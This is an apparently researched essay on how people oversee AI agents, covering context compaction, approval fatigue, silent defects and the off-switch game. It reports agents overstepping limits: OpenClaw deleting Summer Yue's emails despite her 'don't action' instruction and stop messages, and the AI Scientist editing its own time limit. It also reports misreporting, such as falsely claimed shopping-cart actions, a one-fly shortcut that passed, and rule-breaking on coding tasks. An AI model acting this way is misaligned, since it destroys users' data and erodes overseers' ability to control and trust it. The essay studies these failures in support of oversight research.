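The AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the model was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists gave the predictions some weight, but too little, and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same image. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. An ideal combination of the radiologists' judgement and the model's predictions would have scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the model alone. So the radiologists' judgement contained useful information that most of them failed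 to combine with the predictions.

These radiologists worked remotely and never met the patients, so the experiment tests the value of information about the patient rather than of being in the room. This is encouraging for remote oversight, because some of what a local overseer knows can evidently help someone far away who sees it on a screen.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) is a more recent test, and it studied college advisers who learn about students' interests and struggles in regular meetings. It examined whether the advisers' interventions were related to students' later grades and persistence, after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. It reports evidence of expertise, but such a relationship is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. An adviser's help may raise a student's grades, so a link between help and grades doesn't prove that the adviser picked the right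 students.

### Where local judgement misleads

Local overseers see a narrow sample of an agent's actions. A developer who has approved thirty deletions without trouble may conclude that the agent is safe. But if one deletion in a hundred is disastrous, she had about a 74% chance of seeing thirty good ones in a row. Knowing her own files doesn't correct this mistake, and may make her overconfident.

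Overseers with local knowledge may also have a stake in the result. Maintainers, for example, know their projects better than anyone, but they also have to review what agents send them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how readily they would accept human and AI revisions that had passed the automated checks. For changes that only reorganise existing code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. This could be prejudice, or sensible caution from people who have learned that passing the checks means less when an AI wrote the code.

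Some rejections have little to do with the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers refused to review AI-generated code on principle, while others gave no reason for rejecting a pull request except that it looked AI-generated. The study notes that such maintainers may have been tired after handling many poor requests, or may have discussed their reasons in private.

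When maintainers keep their reasons private, a remote overseer cannot tell from the record whether a decision rested on excellent local knowledge or a bad mood. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed 38.8% of the rejected requests without explanation.

In the courts, the same discretion can cause serious injustice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A judge who sees the defendant in person has more information than a risk score contains, but some of it, such as the defendant's race, should not affect the decision. Alur and colleagues cite evidence that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

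People close to a task may also lack the technical expertise to check an agent's work. The owner of some code, for example, may not understand what an agent has written in it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who programmed with and without coding agents. The agents made the initial work more accurate but left users with a poorer understanding of their own code. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as that of experts but understood it less well. Such a novice can still explain what the program is for, which the agent may have misunderstood, but would probably struggle to find a security hole in it.

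The last danger is overriding a system that is right. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions, consulted a language model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from not much better than chance to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so on average they would have done better by always adopting its answer. The result is weak evidence about people with private information, because nothing suggests that these participants knew anything relevant that the model did not. A local overseer should do better on questions where she has such information, but may do just as badly on the others.

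### Local and remote overseers on the same task

As of November 2026, no published study appears to have compared how local and remote human overseers judge the same language-model agent's work, so the evidence for preferring either group is indirect.

The closest comparison, *PersonaCUABench* (2026), uses a simulated user. Agents operate a computer on behalf of users with different needs. A language model plays the user, is given the user's full need, and rates the agent's work on a five-point scale. Two human annotators rated 990 outputs on the same scale. They saw the dialogue, the final answer, and the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs, but not the original task.

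When the agent delivered its work, the annotators came within one point of the simulated user on 78% and 80% of outputs. But the simulated user's ratings separated successful work from failures better than ratings from outside the conversation did, which supports the idea that knowing the purpose helps. However, the simulated user has none of the habits, fatigue or self-interest that affect a real one. It also rated the work against the need it was supposed to meet, which gave it an advantage almost by design.

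Studies with real local experts don't compare them with competent outsiders. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the rate may be different for current ones. The result shows that the tests missed things maintainers care about, but not that spotting them required local knowledge, because a competent engineer who had never seen the project might have rejected many of the same changes.

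Many oversight experiments remove local knowledge. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight web tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. For the solo tasks, they used fictional personal details supplied by the researchers, so nobody could notice that an agent had chosen the wrong home address or a subscription they already had. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent, but did not compare local and remote overseers either.

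Invented tasks protect participants' privacy and ensure that everyone faces the same problem. But an invented task has no real owner, so an experimenter would have to simulate local knowledge by giving some participants facts that others lack. Such a test would measure the value of those facts and would miss the knowledge people gain over years in a job, along with the attachments that come with it.

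Using real tasks makes it hard to decide which judgements are correct. If the standard is the owner's satisfaction, her judgements are correct by definition, even when she is pleased with code that contains a security hole. If outside experts set the standard, they may mark her down for enforcing a purpose they know nothing about. A fair comparison needs outcomes that neither side controls, such as whether a deleted file turns out to be needed or whether a program fails in use, and those may take months to appear.

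## How the agent's picture and the overseer's come apart

An overseer and an agent can start from the same instruction and be working from different ones two hours later. The overseer's picture is what she perceives, understands and expects, while the agent's is, for practical purposes, its context.

Take the developer who wants disk space. Suppose that this time she knows srv-14 is the production server. She asks the agent to free 50 gigabytes across her laptop, the test server and srv-14, but to delete nothing on srv-14 until she says so. The morning might go like this:

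| Time | Event | Agent's context | Developer's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | She gives the instruction | Free 50 GB; wait before touching srv-14 | The same |
| 9:20 | The agent opens a note in a log folder | These logs are safe to delete | She hasn't read the note |
| 9:45 | The finance team asks her to keep the logs | No change | The logs must stay |
| 10:10 | A colleague moves last year's orders into "old-data" | An outdated file listing | Also outdated |
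| 10:30 | Compaction | Free 50 GB; srv-14 is next | srv-14 is still off limits |
| 10:40 | The agent hands srv-14 to a second agent | Clear 20 GB on srv-14 | She doesn't know there is a second agent |
| 11:00 | The agent reports | "Removed 50 GB of temporary files" | The job went well |

By 11:00 the only copy of the orders may be gone, and the report gives her no reason to look.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks of an agent and what the agent does. The person supplies a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and software carries out the plan with tools. Errors can occur in turning the goal into a plan or the plan into actions. Passi and Singh stress that the person also delegates discretion, since the agent decides how to do the job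 and may change its approach partway through. Some gap is therefore normal even when nothing has malfunctioned. They don't classify the events in the table, but each fits fairly clearly into their scheme.

### What only one side learns

The agent's picture and the overseer's differ a little even at the start of a session. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, shows the company's core instructions loading before anything the user types, with the note "You never see it." The agent then reads files and command output far faster than anyone would want to follow. The developer can read most of this, but reading it all would defeat the purpose of delegating.

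What the agent reads affects how it turns a goal into a plan. After it reads the note at 9:20, the logs seem like an obvious thing to delete. The developer might know that the note is five years old and wrong, but she can't object to a note she hasn't seen.

At 9:45 the overseer knows that her goal has changed, but the agent doesn't, and its plan still fits the old goal. (People also change their criteria just because they have seen early results.) An agent that followed its instructions exactly would still delete the logs. The overseer could tell it not to, but she would first have to realise that its plan involves them.

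The gap between plan and execution arises when the environment changes. After 10:10 the developer and the agent still agree about what is in "old-data", but both are wrong, so comparing their pictures would not reveal the mistake. Saved notes can make this worse. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which a memory that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed.

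### How compaction loses an instruction

A model can take in only so many tokens, or word fragments. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens near the limit. When the space in use reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95%, the program that runs the agent prompts the model to summarise the work so far. The program then replaces the old context with a new one containing the summary and an instruction to continue. When the new context fills up, the model writes another summary, which draws on the first summary rather than the original conversation.

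The reduction is drastic. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, histories of 100,000 tokens shrank to a few hundred. At 10:30 the developer's agent might produce this:

> The goal is to free 50 GB. So far, 30 GB has been removed from the laptop and the test server. The next step is to clear space on the remaining machine, srv-14, where "old-data" takes up 22 GB.

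Every sentence in the summary is accurate and helps the agent continue, but the summary omits the restriction on srv-14. Salle and colleagues suspect that such losses usually happen because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a restriction, though not correctly. The agent now plans toward a different goal from the one the developer set.

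She gets no sign of this, because her message is still in the chat window. *Sessions and memory*, part of the documentation for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, explains that the full conversation stays on disk and that compaction, which runs silently by default, changes only what the model sees on its next turn.

### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw was also the agent in the best-known case of a lost instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using it to sort her email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone. The method had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. She then gave the agent her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

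Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts on his weblog and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all the processes there.

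The screenshot shows the commands, the messages and their times. The rest is Yue's account, including the trial on the toy inbox, the original instruction, how she stopped the agent at the computer, and her explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she "believes" the larger volume set off compaction, and "believes" seems the right verb. She also suspected a leftover instruction to "be proactive" in the agent's files. She had deleted every one she could find, but told a commenter that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out.

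The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. That entry is based on a single news article.

Before 6:00, Yue wrongly expected the agent to wait, as it had for weeks. By 6:01 she could see the commands, understood that they broke her instruction, and presumably expected more of them, so she had all three levels of situational awareness. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she had epistemic access but no causal power, at least from her phone. A clearer display would not have helped her at that point. A notice of the compaction might have helped earlier, if she had known what compaction can do to an instruction.

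It is unclear why her messages failed. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, released the day after her post judging by its number, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but two of her four messages match these phrases so closely that the change is almost certainly connected to them. If the earlier version didn't recognise the phrases, those two messages would have reached the agent as ordinary chat, if they reached it at all. *Steering queue*, OpenClaw documentation from later in the year, describes settings under which ordinary messages wait until the agent has finished its current run. Yue's settings are unknown. Alternatively, the model may have received the messages and carried on regardless.

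### How often instructions survive

Wang and colleagues re-created the incident to find out whether compaction could cause it. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it an inbox of 460 emails and a working delete tool, and asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. A script kept prompting it to continue but never sent approval for a deletion. Compaction happened when the context passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers collected 20 of these compaction summaries and continued from each one five times, with a differently worded prompt each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

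The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction to wait (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 summaries. They suggest that losing the instruction makes unapproved deletion much more likely but not certain, perhaps because the original task was only to make suggestions.

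The researchers also tried repeating the instruction immediately after compaction, which cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one failure, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. An agent can evidently violate an instruction that is still in its context. Passi and Singh give another example, an automated research system called the AI Scientist. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

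The inbox experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but can't confirm it, because the experiment's model and emails may have differed from hers in ways that matter.

Other tests give very different rates of survival, depending on what the instructions are about and where they come from:

| Instructions | Study | Kept through one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Planted at the start of long histories | Wang and colleagues | 17% on average |
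| Found in real software issues | Wang and colleagues | 28.6% at best |
| Rules against cheating in a programming task | Salle and colleagues | About 69% |
| What not to do or touch, in real coding sessions | Salle and colleagues | 63% |
| How to work, in real coding sessions | Salle and colleagues | 64% |
| What to build, in real coding sessions | Salle and colleagues | 94% |

The 17% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Wang and colleagues added one of 15 instructions to the first message of each history, and some histories combined more than a hundred separate chats. Little in such a history indicates that a stray sentence from the first chat still applies in the last. Most of the summarising models were also fairly small. The larger GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the material.

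Salle and colleagues used a language model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real sessions with a coding agent. Another model judged that 81% of these instructions appeared in the next summary, though a second judge from a different model family put the figure nearer 75%. Most of the lost instructions were of the kind that matters most for oversight. If a summary omits a half-built feature, the agent can rediscover it by reading its own files, but it has no such way to recover an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" that the user gave only in the chat.

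Successive summaries also lose more of the agent's constraints. In the programming task, agents had to rebuild an existing program from its behaviour under three rules: no copying the program, no using the internet, and no deriving their version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules and the tenth about two, even though agents were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out about 2.7. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

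When agents in these runs cheated, they began before the first compaction, so the runs don't show that the missing rules caused it. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so an overseer who judged those agents by their progress would have had no sign that the rules were gone.

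The length of the history also matters, which helps explain why a trial on a small test inbox can mislead. On one set of histories, Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of instructions survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, and that the share fell as the histories grew. A small enough inbox never triggers compaction, so weeks of success with one don't show whether an instruction would survive it.

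Wang and colleagues tested a remedy that takes fairly little compute. A small model read each user message, kept a separate list of standing instructions, and added that list to the context after every compaction. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and the agent's model chose the compliant response 93 to 96% of the time. The model was choosing between two described responses, which is easier than following a rule through hours of real work.

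### Sub-agents and final reports

At 10:40 the developer's agent hands srv-14 to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job with its own context. The sub-agent may have only the information the first agent writes to it, so a hand-off can omit a restriction, just as a summary can. The hand-off also creates a gap between the two agents, in addition to the one between the main agent and the overseer, because one step of the main agent's plan becomes the sub-agent's entire goal.

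An overseer could read the messages between agents, but few people would read a long log to check the answer to a short question. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a system of five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

Data can also become misaligned when an agent moves it between tools. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine work. One task is to label each frame of a video by whether a fruit fly's leg is on the ground. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent with a sound plan can still put every label on the wrong frame if it moves data between them without adjusting the numbering. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

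A misleading report after execution hides the existing gap. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By luck that fly was close to the average, so the results fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the numbers. The lead researcher called the numbers "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Other reports are false, as when an agent claims to have put an item in a shopping cart and hasn't.

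Asking the agent for an explanation is a poor way to find out. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw apologised, said it had saved a hard rule to get approval first, and added "It won't happen again." She could open a file to check that the rule had been saved, but the promise gave her very little assurance because she had already given the agent such a rule once.

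### Which differences matter

Most differences between the agent's picture and the overseer's are harmless. The agent may have read 4,000 file names that the developer will never see, and the developer may know that a holiday video filled the disk. Neither fact affects any decision she has to make, and an overseer who tried to eliminate every such difference would have no time to oversee the agent.

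A difference between the agent's picture and the overseer's matters when knowing about it would lead the overseer to act differently and she still has time to do so. The finance team's request matters at 9:45 because the developer would tell the agent to leave the logs alone. Once the agent has deleted the logs, the request matters only if there is a backup.

So the same difference can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. Someone who wanted a rough idea of how flies react to light might not care that the agent had measured only one fly, but a scientist who intends to publish could not use the result. A label that is off by one frame hardly affects an estimate of how long a fly spent walking, but it could ruin a study of exactly when each leg touches the ground.

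The outcome is a poor guide to which differences mattered. In 47 of the 100 inbox sessions, the instruction was missing but the agent deleted nothing. A user who saw only the intact inbox would conclude that nothing had gone wrong, but if she had known the instruction was missing, she would surely have repeated it before letting the agent continue.

The developer can't apply this test to a difference she doesn't know about, but she can look for the most likely and most harmful ones by asking the agent, before it deletes anything, which restrictions still apply. If the line about srv-14 is no longer in the agent's context, the agent will probably leave it out of its answer.

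## Why people who watch agents miss errors

The developer whose agent lost the restriction on srv-14 had nothing on her screen to warn her. But people also miss errors they could have found with the information they had. In Pew's terms, their actual awareness falls short of their obtainable awareness. Human-factors researchers studied this gap in factories and cockpits decades before AI agents existed.

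### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked mainly at process plants where computers had taken over most of the control. The remaining operators had to watch the automatic system and step in if it failed. She argued that automation left them badly prepared for both jobs.

Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without practice. When an experienced operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent years only watching may be a novice again. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and usually needs more skill than in normal operation because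 something has gone wrong.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This problem applies more to someone supervising a quiet fleet of vehicles than to a developer, who usually has too much to read because her agent may produce pages of output in a minute.

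If a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than people can, even an attentive operator can't check those decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A coding agent that keeps revising its work until the error messages stop may similarly hide a fault.

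In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account by having people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field, which then failed. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

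A meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked each experiment's conditions by how much the machine did and by how people fared, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the outcome rose with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
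|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation tends to help while it works and hurt when it stops working. The evidence on awareness is weaker than the average suggests, since awareness fell in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The meta-analysis also counted some failures to notice the machine's mistakes as signs of low awareness, so it can't show that low awareness caused such failures.

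Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed a situation with automation that also selected an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. An agent that chooses and runs its own commands is well past the point where automation starts selecting actions. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and it measures how consistently performance got worse, not by how much.

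In the pooled results, each step up in automation seemed to carry some additional risk, which gave little support to the idea that a medium degree of automation keeps most of the benefits and avoids the losses. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, one of those two experiments, describes this idea as a common assumption.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data like these can predict performance in a complex workplace. They have a point, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The breakdowns were also complete, whereas an agent usually keeps working after it makes a mistake.

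How people use their spare attention also affects their awareness. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, drivers of automated cars who turned to other tasks had worse awareness than manual drivers. Similarly, a user of coding agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

### What 36 programmers missed

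That user was one of 12 regular users of generative AI whom the researchers interviewed before running an experiment. Many of them described continuing to prompt, approve commands and ask for fixes while checking only whether the final result seemed to work. Some did this on purpose when little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards, including one who said it "snapped me out of it" when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews can only uncover lapses that people eventually noticed, so the researchers needed tasks in which they knew where the errors were.

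In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it contained a silent defect, an error that causes no failed test, alarm or other visible sign. In the other two the code failed automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

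In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one. With other defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%. The paper gives no comparable rate for visible failures, and such a rate would mean little because nobody could hand over the work until the checks passed.

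People who missed a silent defect were usually confident that the code met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people may use the scale differently.

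Nearly all the participants did some checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required checks. The tasks ended in these ways:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
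| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Generic checks were the biggest reason for failure. Participants reran the example that came with the task, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Five other participants had the wrong output on the screen but didn't recognise it as wrong, which was a failure of comprehension rather than perception.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Keyboard activity would therefore have been a misleading measure of oversight, and eye movements and heart rate were not reliable measures either.

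After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful too, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants detected about 40% of silent defects whether they came before or after the visible failure.

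It is unclear whether people do better or worse in ordinary work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than most users would tolerate, and participants had their work marked after three tasks, which few people do in ordinary work. Both should have made them more suspicious than usual. But they had no stake in the code, and one reported checking less carefully because the tasks felt low-stakes.

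### What a passing test shows

One participant ran the test cases and the required checks, saw that both passed, and assumed that the solution was correct. But a passing test is evidence against a defect only if the defect would have made the test less likely to pass.

When a member pays 100 dollars and gets a full refund, the billing function should return a total of zero, but the defective version ignores the refund and returns 100. It handles ordinary and cancelled charges correctly, so tests with those charges pass, and only a test with a refund can reveal the defect.

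Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability p that the function mishandles refunds. Let q be the probability that a function with this defect would pass the test, and assume that a correct one always passes. After a pass, the probability of the defect is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

If there is a 30% chance that the software mishandles refunds and the test contains no refunds, every defective version would pass, so the probability stays at 30% even after a hundred such tests. If half of the defective versions would fail the test, a pass lowers the probability to about 18%. If all of them would fail, a pass lowers it to zero. Tests without refunds can still rule out other errors.

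Likewise, a check that the developer's disk now has 50 gigabytes free would pass whether the agent had deleted temporary files or last year's orders.

Asking the agent to write the tests may not help. An agent that misreads a brief and treats refunds as cancellations might make the same mistake in both the code and the test, so the code would pass. *Looks Fine to Me* argues that the value of such tests depends on whether the user understands what they cover and what they leave out. One participant found an error by noticing that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, though the brief said that case shouldn't matter. When the participant tried mixed case, the code failed.

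### Approval fatigue and experienced users

An approval request gives the overseer a chance to catch an error in time, but someone who gets one every few seconds may stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a person who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time and saves a lot of effort, which helps explain how the habit forms.

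Willison wrote in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". He prefers a mode in which the agent runs without constantly asking for approval, but notes that the mode doesn't prevent every damaging action.

Experienced users seem to agree with him. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

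Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting, which suggests that they are still watching. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this interpretation some support. If approval fatigue is real, people who stop approving each step may lose very little oversight.

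The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The share of turns they interrupt is only four percentage points higher than for less experienced users. Part of that rise may occur without any increase in objections, because someone who approves each step can object by rejecting a request, while someone who has turned the requests off can only interrupt. In addition, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with careful checking.

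People may also watch agents less closely on complex tasks. Anthropic estimated that, among agents other companies had built on its models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

The data don't show whether oversight becomes more selective or just weaker, because they don't include the number of errors there were to catch. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, 30 of them to correct a mistake. With that same interruption rate, she could have caught nearly all of the agent's serious mistakes, if it made 33, or a tenth of them, if it made 300.

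Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however carefully people watch. The product also requires approvals by default, so some people may take a while to change the setting. Users who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, and they may have trusted it more from the start. The two trends are also averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the people who turn off approvals are the same ones who interrupt.

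Anthropic's figures for its own staff have a similar problem. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may well have improved and needed less help. But a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted work with a hidden defect as a success.

In the 36-person experiment, participants who had used agents more were no better at fixing silent defects, but those who knew Python better were. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The results are still weak evidence that an overseer's skill at the task matters more than practice at supervising.

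### Whether using agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them, because agents take over the work through which people learn to weigh evidence and recognise when something is wrong. With less practice, people become less able to judge an agent's work and may rely on the agent even more. People who are new to a field may never acquire these skills.

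Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the damage could spread from users to the agents. Developers may train or evaluate agents partly on whether users approve their work. A tired overseer might approve a confident, easily skimmed plan that an alert one would have questioned. If the developer treats that approval as a success, training will favor similar plans that are even harder to question. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

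The evidence for skill loss is suggestive at best. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's own reports and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. But writing an essay with a chatbot is different from overseeing an agent, and a change in brain activity during a task doesn't show that a skill has been lost. One of the 12 interviewees for *Looks Fine to Me* said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Such self-reports are worth taking seriously, but they can't show how much skill people have lost or whether the loss made them miss errors.

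The best reply to concerns about human oversight is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Programmers, for example, may write less code and get better at reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, so the user must keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their first point shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it.

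Whether people adapt probably depends on whether they find out about their mistakes. Bainbridge thought that operators develop the knowledge they need only by using it and getting feedback on how well it worked. Participants in the 36-person experiment improved after they saw their results. Someone who approves a silent defect at work may not hear about it for months, if ever, and until then has reason to think the check was good enough. So people may learn to catch the kinds of errors they hear about quickly but stay bad at catching the rest.

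How well people oversee agents today may also be a poor guide to how well later overseers will do. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, many of the programmers who now review agents' code learned to write code themselves. Testing the skill-loss argument properly will require measuring how well people oversee agents when they have learned the job with an agent from the first day.

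## When an agent should leave the decision to a person

An overseer who catches only some errors has little attention to spare for decisions the agent could make just as well alone. But an agent that rarely asks will eventually act on something that only the overseer understands. Researchers have used game theory to work out when an agent should defer, which means waiting for a human decision instead of acting.

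Their models are tiny, and most have just one agent, one person and one action that either goes ahead or doesn't. They are a poor guide to how any particular agent behaves, since a language model doesn't solve a game before it asks a question. But researchers can use them to calculate what an ideal agent and an ideal overseer would do, and some of the results are surprising.

### The off-switch game

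Most of this work builds on a game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues described in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot has a possible action worth U to a person, where U can be negative. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of U, which the person knows.

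Suppose the developer's agent is about to delete a directory. It estimates a 90% chance that the deletion is worth +10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Deleting at once yields 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and doing nothing yields 0. If the agent waits for her decision, she approves the deletion if it is harmless and rejects it if it is harmful, which yields 9 on average, 5 more than deleting at once.

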